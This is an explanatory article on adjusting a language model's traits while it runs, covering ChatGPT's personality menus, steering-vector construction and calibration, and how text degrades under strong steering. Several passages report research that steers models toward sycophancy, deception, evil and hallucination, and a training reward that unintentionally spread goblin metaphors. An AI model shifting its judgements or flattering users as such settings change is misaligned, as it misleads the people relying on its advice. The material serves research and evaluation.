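# Consistency of an AI model's character when its traits are adjusted during use

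## What it means to adjust a model's character while it is running

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model trained to reply as an assistant, and most chatbots have a recognisable manner, such as gushing or dry. Training sets much of that manner, but developers, businesses, users and other software can now strengthen or weaken parts of it while the model is in use. Does the chatbot remain one agent with one set of judgements, speaking more or less kindly, or does each setting produce a somewhat different agent?

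A woman who wants to open a bakery that sells bread by subscription might set a chatbot's warmth to "more", paste in her business plan and ask whether it is any good. The reply starts with congratulations and praise for the neighbourhood she has chosen, then mentions that her rent looks high for the number of subscribers she expects. If she sets warmth to "less" and asks again, the reply opens with the rent and leaves out the congratulations.

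The baker asked for less warmth and got it, so nothing is wrong so far. The order of the points is harder to judge, because it changes what a reader takes away. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, a columnist's guide to ChatGPT's menus, points out that an opening compliment makes people read the rest more kindly than they should. The baker could get the same facts in two replies, yet sign the lease after one and hesitate after the other. That is probably tolerable, since she chose the setting and can read to the end.

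Other differences would be much worse. Suppose the warm reply left out the rent, forecast a profit in six months instead of two years, or recommended signing the lease when the cool reply recommended against it, even though nothing about the bakery had changed. A friend can break bad news gently one day and bluntly the next and still be the same friend, but their opinion of the lease is unreliable if it depends on their mood.

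OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said it wants something similar. In the post *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, the company's applications chief, wrote that most people need directness at some times and empathy at others, but want a single assistant that adapts its tone rather than "split personalities". She added that if she could fully edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, and that this would plainly be a bad idea.

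A single pair of replies proves little in the bakery test. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question at the same setting can get different answers. And if the baker asks twice in one conversation, the model processes its first answer along with her second question. A fair test would ask the question many times at each setting, in a new conversation each time, and check whether the answers differ more between settings than within one.

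### Character, traits and controllers

A model's character is the fairly stable pattern of traits, values and manner that it shows across situations, though it can still change. There is some evidence that models have one. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of how personality scores change with context, first measured a range of models under neutral conditions. It averaged five independent runs and found a stable, reproducible baseline. Neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, was low in every model. The researchers then gave the models different locations and life events as context and measured how far the scores shifted.

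A trait is an aspect of character that can be stronger or weaker, such as warmth, humour or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A persona is the character the model is currently acting out. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a baker who asks a model about her rent is talking to the Assistant, its default persona. If she asks it to answer as a pirate, the persona changes, but she would presumably want its opinion of the rent to stay the same.

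A trait control is any setting that strengthens or weakens a trait while the model is in use. The controller is whoever or whatever changes the setting. The baker was her own controller, but a developer can do the same job for a whole product. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for programmers, gives sample instructions for professional, efficient, fact-based and exploratory agents. ChatGPT itself can also offer to update a user's settings when the user keeps asking for a certain tone.

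It matters who controls the warmth setting. The baker knows she moved it, so she can allow for the change. If a business customer or a program had moved it, she would see only that her adviser had become harsher about the lease.

### How a control can reach into the model

Some trait controls work through text. The developer puts instructions before the conversation, and the model processes them like any other words. Other controls change the numbers inside the model.

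A model processes each token through a series of layers, often dozens, computing many numbers called activations. One list of these numbers, the residual stream, runs through all the layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers have found that some traits correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers. A direction is another list of the same length, called a steering vector when software uses it to adjust a trait. Adding the vector for warmth to the residual stream while the model is writing makes the text warmer, and subtracting it makes the text colder. The steering strength is the number by which the software multiplies the vector before adding it. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*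 (2026) tested a range of strengths on three traits and found that each trait rose steadily as the strength increased and fell as the strength went below zero.

Adjusting a model's character this way requires no retraining, which is much of the appeal. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which steers personality by a related method, stresses that an operator can switch the adjustment on and off while the model is in use.

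The operator can also be software, as in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), a study of how personas figure in a model's reasoning. A statistical model first selected five pairings of a persona with a paragraph position. As the language model wrote, a small program counted blank lines to track the current paragraph, and strengthened or weakened the matching traits only in that paragraph. If a business adviser worked this way, its character could change several times within one answer.

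### Three meanings of "coherent"

Developers who say that a model stayed coherent under adjustment may mean any of several things, and the baker should care which.

The most modest is text coherence: whether a response is intelligible and hangs together as text. Researchers check it more or less automatically. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses, to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. For 22 of the traits, the study covered 660 combinations of trait, layer and strength, with about 200 answers for each. The personality-sliders paper used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and counted a setting as a failure if perplexity rose by more than 50%. Both checks are sensible, but a well-written answer that told the baker to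 sign a ruinous lease would pass them.

Profile consistency is more demanding, because it requires the traits and values that nobody adjusted to stay where they were. If adjusting one trait moves others, that movement is called leakage. Some leakage seems likely. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* describes tuning one trait at a time and says others are expected to shift with it, but leaves the measurement to later work. Some leakage may not be a fault. Warmth overlaps in meaning with agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits (the others are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism), so it would be odd if raising warmth left agreeableness unchanged. The baker would complain if the adjustment also changed something she had no reason to connect with warmth, such as caution about money.

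Continuity means that the model remains recognisably the same agent over time, including across a change of setting. Philosophers have argued about what would have to persist for this to be true. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out several options and favours the virtual instance view. This view counts one individual per conversation, namely the model while it handles that conversation, even if the work moves between machines. David Chalmers has proposed the thread view, on which the individual can survive a switch to another model if the new model takes over the conversation so far.

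Neither view helps the baker much. If she changes the warmth setting mid-conversation, the model and the conversation stay the same, so on either view she is still dealing with the same individual, even if its advice has flipped. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) offers a more practical test. It argues that a chatbot character has a mind, and persists, if it shows real psychological patterns that allow people to predict its behaviour accurately and robustly. The baker can use this test without accepting the claim about minds, by checking whether what she knew of the adviser before she changed the setting still lets her predict what it will do.

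A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If both replies to the baker are fluent, but the model recommends the lease in the warm reply and advises against it in the cool one, it passes on text coherence but fails on profile consistency.

Now suppose she gets the same verdict at every setting when she asks in fresh conversations. Halfway through a long conversation, she turns warmth down, and the next reply ignores the subscriber numbers they had agreed on and criticises the earlier advice as if someone else had given it. The adviser's traits and values are intact, but it has lost continuity with the earlier part of the conversation.

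The reverse can also happen. If extra warmth always brought the same modest amount of flattery, profile consistency would fail, but in a regular way, and after a few weeks she would learn to discount the flattery. Predictable leakage seems easier to live with than erratic leakage. And if the steering strength is so high that the reply collapses into "wonderful, wonderful, wonderful", it no longer contains an opinion to compare with anything.

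### What ChatGPT users can already change

ChatGPT has the most familiar trait controls. During 2025 it had presets called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), which also reports that users openly rebelled when the chatbot's personality changed. In its November model announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. The company also began a small trial of finer controls over how concise, warm and easy to scan the replies were, and how often they used emoji.

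ChatGPT's finer controls, which OpenAI calls Characteristics, became generally available on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's current help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, lists four menus, for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each with the options More, Default and Less. Only warmth and enthusiasm are traits in the ordinary sense.

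The menus work alongside a base personality, which is either Default or one of six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Together they allow 567 combinations, before counting custom instructions (standing requests that a user writes) and saved memories. OpenAI warns that a saved request for serious replies can override or weaken the chosen personality. A new base personality also takes effect in existing conversations. But if the baker asks for an email to her landlord, for example, its tone should follow her instructions and the context rather than the chosen personality.

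The settings can conflict. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, the reporter chose the Cynical personality, raised warmth and enthusiasm, and told ChatGPT that Christmas was a few days away. ChatGPT mocked everyone's plans to sort their lives out in January ("Adorable optimism") and then advised him to be gentler with himself. He liked the reply, but it is hard to say what the correct output for that combination of settings would have been.

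According to OpenAI, reducing warmth should make a response more neutral in tone without changing its length or completeness, and changing ChatGPT's personality should not affect its abilities or safety rules. But the company's own sample answers suggest that it is hard to change the manner of an answer without changing its content. In response to a request for job interview tips, the warmer sample recommends strong stories, practice out loud and curiosity about the team. The cooler one also recommends researching the company and checking the logistics.

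The samples for the seven base personalities are more informative. All seven agree that some ants farm fungi. When asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, Default answers "Technically… maybe" and Candid answers "not really". When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour, Friendly, Professional and Candid reply that they probably are, while Efficient replies that no conclusion is possible without more data. OpenAI presumably picked these examples to show contrast, and many of them are only opening lines, so they can't serve as a measurement. Still, the personalities agreed on the settled fact and differed on the questions of judgement. An opinion on a business plan is also a matter of judgement, so it could vary in the same way.

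The line between style and behavior is even less clear for developers. OpenAI's guide for programmers describes personality as a matter of style and tone, but its sample "fact-based" personality includes instructions not to agree with claims that conflict with the evidence and not to fill gaps with invented details. The sample "efficient" personality has no such instructions, so a developer who switched to it from the fact-based one to get shorter answers would also remove instructions about honesty.

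### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published how the Characteristics menus work internally. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported that they likely extend the custom instructions feature, which would make them a text control, but OpenAI does not confirm this in its help pages.

OpenAI has revealed more about one base personality, Nerdy, because it went wrong. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Nerdy combined a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) with a training reward for replies in a nerdy style. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026,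 but the next model, which had never offered it, mentioned goblins even more often. The goblins were harmless, but the case shows that building an optional setting can change the default character, even for people who have never chosen that setting. OpenAI has not said whether Warmth has its own training reward.

Research on steering vectors supports only limited conclusions about ChatGPT. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers mostly do it on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model. These researchers can vary the strength continuously and increase it until the text becomes incoherent. ChatGPT's menus give users three positions, all chosen by OpenAI. If the menus work through text, the model is following an instruction, which may have quite different side effects from a shift in its activations. If a steering vector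 for warmth makes an open model too kind about business plans, that is a good reason to suspect that ChatGPT's Warmth menu does the same, but confirming it would require testing the menu itself.

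## How a trait control is built and calibrated

A developer who wants to give an open-weight model a finer warmth control than ChatGPT's three-position menu has to find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to warmth, then decide how far each setting should move the activations along it. Deciding how far is harder than finding the direction, which is now fairly easy.

### Finding the direction

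Most researchers find the direction by subtraction. They prompt the model to answer some questions warmly and the same questions coldly, and record its activations at one layer. They then average each set and subtract one average from the other. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the two averages as μ₊ and μ₋, so the steering vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

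To steer the model, software takes the residual stream h at that layer and replaces it with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

Each activation in a real model is a list of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the warm answers to two questions gave activations of (4, 1) and (6, 3), and the cold answers gave (1, 2) and (3, 4). The warm average is (5, 2) and the cold average is (2, 3). Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives v = (3, −1). Suppose the baker then asks about her rent, and the residual stream is (2, 2) as the model writes a word. Adding v at a strength of 1 changes that to (5, 1), and a strength of 2 changes it to (8, 0). A strength of −1 gives (−1, 3), which should make the text colder.

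Both sets answer the same questions, so whatever the activations contain about rent or bread should appear in both averages and cancel out in the subtraction, leaving mostly warmth. Any other consistent difference between the sets also remains. If the warm answers also agreed with the user more often, the vector would contain some agreement, which is one way that adjusting one trait can change others.

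Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this recipe in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and many later papers use their version. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. The developer supplies only a description of the trait, which a strong language model uses to write five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide for an LLM judge. Half of the questions are for building the vector and half are for testing it. The target model answers under both kinds of prompt, and software averages the residual stream over the words of each answer.

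Building a trait control takes many sampled answers. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used 1,000 answers meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to show its opposite. For each side, they sampled ten answers for every combination of twenty questions and five prompts. Some answers don't follow their prompt, so the judge scores them all and those that fail are discarded. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applied the method to altruism, kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored below 50.

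The developer must also pick a layer. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tried a range of layers at a strength of 2 and, for each trait, chose the layer that produced the strongest expression of it while keeping the text acceptably coherent. *Persona Matters* (2026) used a layer about halfway through the model for every trait, without a search.

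Building a trait vector by averaging a model's answers assumes that the model will act out the trait when prompted. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil character, which left no evil answers to average. The researchers had to take the vector from a fine-tuned version instead.

Linear regression can also be used to find a trait's direction. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They recorded its activations as it answered ordinary questions in character, then used regression to find the directions that best predicted the questionnaire scores. This method uses degrees of a trait, whereas the standard recipe uses only "warm" and "cold". The directions reliably changed which statements the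 model picked from a list, but they had limited influence on open-ended text, which is what the baker would be reading.

### Writing the trait into the prompt

An alternative is to tell the model in a prompt how warm to be. *SAC* (2025), a framework for setting personality traits by prompt, uses adjectives to describe five levels of each trait. Its fifth level of warmth is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". Prompts work even on models whose developers keep the internals private.

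A prompt also changes the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this change by running the same reply through the model with and without the prompt and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A prompt for sycophancy changed the activations a lot at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas the standard recipe adds the same vector with the same strength at every word.

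The unevenness of a prompt's pushes may partly explain why the standard recipe often does worse than prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on three models and three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), at the same level of coherence that prompting produced. Prompting got average trait scores of 72 to 96 out of 100, depending on the model, and the standard recipe got 29 to 35. Their method, which learns to imitate the prompt's uneven pushes at every layer, scored 84 to 96. But a trained method with an even push at every layer did nearly as well, so the unevenness can't be the whole explanation.

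A warmth control also has to produce intermediate amounts of warmth. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, vector injection (adding a steering vector) and fine-tuning on four models, using the PsySET benchmark. The table shows some of the results for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. "Success" is the share of open-ended texts that an LLM judge labelled with the intended emotion.

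| Method | Setting | Success | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples | Medium | 84.6% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Prompt with examples | High | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Injection, two middle layers | 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Injection, two middle layers | 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Injection, all layers | 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Injection, all layers | 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

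Prompting was effective and preserved text quality, but asking for more emotion hardly changed the success rate. Adverbs such as "slightly" and "strongly" changed the perceived tone but made no difference on tests of word choice, such as completing word fragments. Changing the strength of injection had a much larger effect, but injection reduced text quality somewhat, and severely when the researchers injected strongly into every layer. The other three models showed the same general pattern.

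The success rate is an imperfect measure of intensity, because a rise from 50% to 75% means that more texts carried the emotion, not necessarily that each text carried more of it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide more direct evidence about intensity from tests of extraversion. Prompts with examples separated introverted from extraverted behaviour very widely, but on one test nearly every answer got the maximum score of 5. Injection into a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt on that test. A control that jumps straight to the maximum cannot make an adviser only slightly warmer.

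Models can also respond the same way to different adverbs of degree. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, and then tried nine other adverbs. With random sampling turned off, the ten adverbs produced only five different typical allocations. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "moderately" gave 45%. When the prompt added that the current share was 75%, all ten gave 80%. Working time is easier to count than warmth, so the result may not carry over to warmth settings, but a developer who offers "slightly warmer" and "somewhat warmer" as separate settings should check that they change the model's behavior by different amounts.

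PsySET's overall ranking of prompting above injection is in dispute. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, built on PsySET's method, and two of them had worked on PsySET. They tested the Big Five traits with open-ended questions about hypothetical situations, and injection beat an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. All three exceptions were Google's Gemma models. Combining a prompt with an injection beat either method alone in 13 of the 14. Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to a better search for the right steering strength. This is plausible because the numbers researchers use for strength are hard to interpret.

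### Why a strength of 2 means nothing by itself

The effect of a given strength depends on the vector's length. In the two-number example, v is about 3.2 units long. If the averages for some other trait were ten times as far apart, a strength of 2 would push ten times as far.

Real vectors vary in length even for a single trait. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built vectors for a model's default assistant character in several languages. The vectors averaged 17.5 units in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 8.9 units in low-resource ones. A strength of 2 would therefore move the activations about 35 units in a high-resource language and 18 in a low-resource one.

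In PsySET, Banayeeanzade and colleagues divided each vector by its own length, so that strength measures distance. But the effect of a given strength still depends on which layers and tokens are steered. Useful strengths ran from about 1 to 8 when they steered a few layers, and from about 0.2 to 0.8 when they steered all of them. Frising and Balcells also steered every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt, and got gibberish above 0.4.

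Traits also respond differently to the same recipe in the same model. Feng and colleagues had an LLM judge score how strongly each trait came through, out of 100, at several strengths of the control. A strength of 2 raised "outgoing" from 45 to 98, but "self-interested" only from 8 to 21, which they attribute to safety training. "Dependable" stayed at about 93, presumably because it was already near the top of the scale. Some traits also rose sooner than others. A strength of 1 raised "careless" from 3 to 84 but "nervous" only from 13 to 46, though both were above 95 at a strength of 2.

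*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* sorted 53 traits by how they responded to steering. It called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at the highest strength. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable if it started low and barely moved, or if the recipe produced no usable vector. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and one intractable, while gpt-oss-20b had only 18 steerable traits. Empathy was natural in both models, so a warmth control might be able to lower warmth much more than raise it.

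The right strength probably also depends on what the user asks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified language model, that most words associated with the target trait become more probable as strength rises, up to a peak, and then less probable. The peak comes at a different strength in each context. The combined probability of all the trait's words follows an S-shaped curve. Their proof assumes that no two concepts share words, which they admit is unrealistic, but they found similar patterns in eleven language models. If they are right, a warmth setting that suits a question about rent could be too strong for one about sourdough.

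### Better units for strength

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, give each trait its own scale. They try many steering strengths, find the range over which the trait's score rises fairly steadily from its lowest to its highest, and relabel the ends of that range −1 and +1. For a trait they call "power", the original scale was useful only between about −0.6 and 0.5. Above 0.5, turning the control up further lowered the score.

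They also propose setting a trait to a level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. If u is the direction of v with its length scaled to 1, and a is the average of the warm answers, the software replaces h with

h + ⟨u, a − h⟩u

The term in angle brackets is how far a lies beyond h in the warm direction, and the formula moves h that far. In the two-number example, it moves (2, 2) to (4.7, 1.1), which is as warm as the average warm answer. It leaves (5, 2) unchanged because that point is already that warm, whereas adding v would have moved it to (8, 1). In tests by Ogasawara and colleagues, mostly on the older model Llama 2 7B, setting and pushing changed traits about equally well. The main benefit of setting is that the developer knows where the activations will end up.

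Blas and colleagues changed the unit of distance. They collected 500 short first-person statements that express a trait, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and 500 that express its opposite. They recorded the model's activations for each statement and found the average, or centroid, of each set. Their vector is half the gap between the centroids:

v = (μ↑ − μ↓) / 2

A strength of 1 covers the distance from the midpoint to either centroid. In the two-number example this vector is (1.5, −0.5), so a strength of 2 on this scale equals a strength of 1 on the ordinary one. Halving the vector is only a convention, but scaling the unit to the gap between the centroids is useful because it makes one step comparable across layers and traits. On a scale of raw distance, the best setting might be 10,000 units out, and a search in small steps would never reach it.

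With this unit, they could raise the strength one step at a time until the text stopped being fluent. They did this for the Big Five traits, in both directions and at every layer, in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smallest Gemma model produced almost no usable results, so they dropped it from the later analysis. For each trait and direction in the other 13 models, they tested ten evenly spaced strengths, from zero up to the one that had produced the strongest effect.

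That made 130 response curves, and most were close to straight. R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was at least 0.95 for 62 of the curves (48%), at least 0.85 for 116 (89%) and at least 0.75 for 125 (96%). So within a control's working range, setting it halfway usually gave about half the effect.

The curves may look straighter than they would over a longer range, though. Each one stopped at the strength with the largest effect, so it excludes any flattening or reversal beyond that point. An S-shaped curve can look fairly straight over that range.

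The centroid unit also doesn't predict how a model will sound at a given setting. The best strength for raising openness in one Gemma model was 8, four times the gap between the centroids. If one unit had been enough to make the model as open as the "open" statements, there would have been little reason to use such a high strength.

The tests were also narrow. Answers began with "I would" and stopped at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A useful reply to the baker would run to several hundred words, and the experiment doesn't show whether half the strength would still give half the effect by the end of a reply that long. The models were small or medium-sized by current standards, and none used extended reasoning before answering.

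### Asking for a score

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that lets a developer request a trait score, such as 40 out of 100 for sycophancy, instead of setting a steering strength. In place of a fixed steering vector, it uses a small trained network that takes the current activations and a written description of the trait and computes which direction to move the activations. The software makes the move in three steps. The total "flow time", T, serves as the steering strength.

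The researchers trained the network on answers that showed each trait clearly, without telling it what score any answer had received. The scores came in afterwards, through calibration. For a trait c and a setting u, they defined the response curve as

s_c(u) = E[J_c(q, y)]

q is a question, y is the model's reply, and J_c(q, y) is the score from 0 to 100 that an LLM judge gives the reply for the trait. E is the average over all questions and repeated replies to each. They estimated this average at 13 settings between 0 and 3, using ten questions and ten replies per question.

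Measurements like these are noisy, so the average sometimes dips as the setting rises. The researchers therefore fitted the closest curve that never falls. If two neighbouring settings scored 30 and then 28, for example, the fitted curve would give both of them 29. They joined the points with straight lines and read the curve backwards. For a requested score r, the setting is

u\*_c(r) = inf{u : ŝ_c(u) ≥ r}

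which means the smallest setting at which the fitted curve, ŝ_c, reaches r. If the curve stood at 50 for a setting of 1.25 and at 70 for a setting of 1.5, a request for 60 would select 1.375.

They then tested each setting on ten new questions, again with ten replies to each. These are the results for sycophancy in Qwen3-8B:

| Requested score | Flow time | Average score on new questions | Coherence (0–100) |
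|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 88.9 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 | 90.0 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 | 92.1 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 | 92.9 |

The averages were in the right order and within about 7 points of the requests. Going from 40 to 60 took about half as much extra flow time as going from 60 to 80, so a developer who had spaced four positions evenly along the strength scale would have got uneven steps in behaviour.

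Each calibration curve applies to only one model and one version of the control. A sycophancy score of 40 required a flow time of 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma. When the researchers trained the Qwen control further, the flow time required for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Using the old curve after this update would presumably have made the model more sycophantic than requested, but the researchers recalibrated and didn't test this.

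### Misses and unreachable requests

Jin and colleagues requested four scores for each of seven traits, making 28 requests per model. The average error was 6.1 points for Llama, 6.2 for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemma. Some errors were much larger. A request for a hallucination score of 80 in Qwen gave 61, and a request for 20 in Llama gave 38.

These errors exclude requested scores that lay outside the fitted curve, which the researchers marked as unreachable before testing. Of the 28 requests, 22 were reachable in Llama, 20 in Qwen and 14 in Gemma, so Gemma's low error covers only half of the requests. Only one optimism score was reachable in each model. The control can't reduce a trait below the model's default, so it can't bring an already optimistic model down to a score of 20.

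Calibration was less reliable at keeping the text coherent. In a separate test on three traits, the researchers chose the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or higher on the calibration questions. On new questions, coherence stayed above 75 for all three traits in Gemma, two in Qwen and one in Llama. A developer who needs a minimum level of coherence should therefore check it again on new questions, preferably ones like those that real users ask.

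The calibration step doesn't depend on the trained network. Jin and colleagues also calibrated ordinary steering vectors on Qwen, using twelve requested scores across three traits. The vectors reached nine of these scores, with an average error of 8.2 points. A further-trained version of their own control reached eleven, with an average error of 6.2 points, and kept the text more coherent. The two averages cover different requests, so they don't show that the new control is more accurate. If a warmth vector is already available, its response curve is worth measuring before building anything more elaborate.

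The meaning of the scores also depends on the judge. A sycophancy score of 60 records how one language model, GPT-4.1-mini, applied one scoring guide to short answers. This behavioural unit is better than a bare multiplier, but the baker might disagree with the judge about what counts as flattery.

### An average, not a reply

Even a perfectly calibrated request sets only the average score over many questions and replies. For example, if two out of five replies score 85 and the other three score 10, the average is 40, but no reply scores close to that.

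The examples that Jin and colleagues print show how far single replies can stray from the requested level. They asked the further-trained version of Qwen whether modern architecture lacks the charm of older styles. At requested flattery levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80, its replies scored 0, 27, 78 and 84. They gave Llama the opinion that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom. Its replies scored 15, 83, 86 and 84, so a request for 40 produced about as much flattery as a request for 80. The researchers chose these examples for readability and warn against treating them as evidence about the accuracy of single replies, though they are what a user would have seen.

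A business that set its adviser's sycophancy to 40 could truthfully report an average score of 40, even if the baker, who asks about her lease only once, got a reply that opened by calling the plan brilliant. To know how often such replies would occur, the business would have to measure the spread of scores at each setting as well as the average.

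## How far a trait can be pushed before the text breaks down

Every steering vector has a strength beyond which replies stop being usable, so a business can calibrate a control and still set it too high. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show this decline in a series of replies. They told Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to be humorous and asked it how to recycle household items. They then added a steering vector for humour at increasing strengths, and an LLM judge scored each reply out of 100.

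| Strength | Humour | Coherence | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | Recycling tips with jokes |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Jokes about Bruce Willis, with scraps of advice |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | A comedy routine that decays into repetition |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Mostly "like" and "totally" |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Almost nothing but "like" |

The prompt alone had made the model nearly as funny as it would get. Steering raised the humour score by at most three points, and that gain came with a 33-point drop in coherence.

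### Why strong steering damages text

The software adds the vector at one layer, and the later layers process the result. Training fitted those layers to the activations that ordinary text produces. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that these activations lie on or near a thin region of activation space, called a manifold. A small push towards warmth stays close to this region, but a large one leaves it, and the later layers become worse at turning the activations into sensible words.

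They express this as a pair of formulas. With α as the steering strength, and the other symbols simplified:

preference = (kα + c) · D(α) + b

utility = u · D(α) + b′

Preference is how strongly the model favours the trait, and utility is its ability to write coherent, on-topic text in the requested format. D(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the activations leave the familiar region. The remaining letters are constants, including k, the gain in preference from each unit of strength.

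Suppose k is 1, c and b are 0, and D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at strengths of 1, 2 and 4. Preference is then 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, so it rises and then falls. Utility only falls, because it has no term that grows with strength.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to measurements from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and R² was above 0.95 in most cases. But the curves have several adjustable constants and could fit many shapes, so the close fit is only modest evidence for the manifold.

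Steered activations are unfamiliar in the strict sense that there is almost surely no prompt that would produce exactly the same ones, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved under fairly realistic assumptions in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. The proof covers gentle steering as well as strong steering, because prompts can reach only separate points in activation space and nearly any push will miss all of them. Since gentle steering often does little harm, the damage must depend on how far the activations have moved, which the proof doesn't address.

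Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out that at extreme steering strengths, a few words associated with the vector dominate the model's output, whatever it was asked. This happens because the model normalises the residual stream before choosing a word, which means rescaling the list of numbers to a standard size. In the two-number example, the warmth vector was (3, −1). Suppose that a question about rent gives activations of (2, 2) and a question about sourdough gives (−4, 5). At a strength of 1, steering moves them to (5, 1) and (−1, 4), which are still very different. At a strength of 100, they become (302, −98) and (296, −95), which are nearly identical after rescaling, so little information about the question remains. When the researchers steered models towards sycophancy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "brilliant", "superior" and "absolutely".

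Any steering appears to reduce a model's predictive accuracy, but very weak steering reduces it only slightly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the loss in accuracy near zero grows with the square of the steering strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the loss. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero in real models.

Text can also degrade without becoming repetitive. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. Steering towards honesty left the length stable.

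### Which behaviours could be steered

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, looked for the same pattern across 50 behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer, with strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. Trait expression generally peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence fell across the whole range and was close to zero at the highest strengths. A few formatting habits, however, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

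The decline in trait expression may partly reflect the way researchers measure it. A judge rating humour will give a low score to a reply that consists of the word "like". Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to two prewritten answers, one with the trait and one without. By that measure, the model's preference for the trait usually levelled off at high strengths. So the model may still favour the trait when its text is too garbled to show it.

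Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model how to behave. These are the average trait scores for four of their five categories:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

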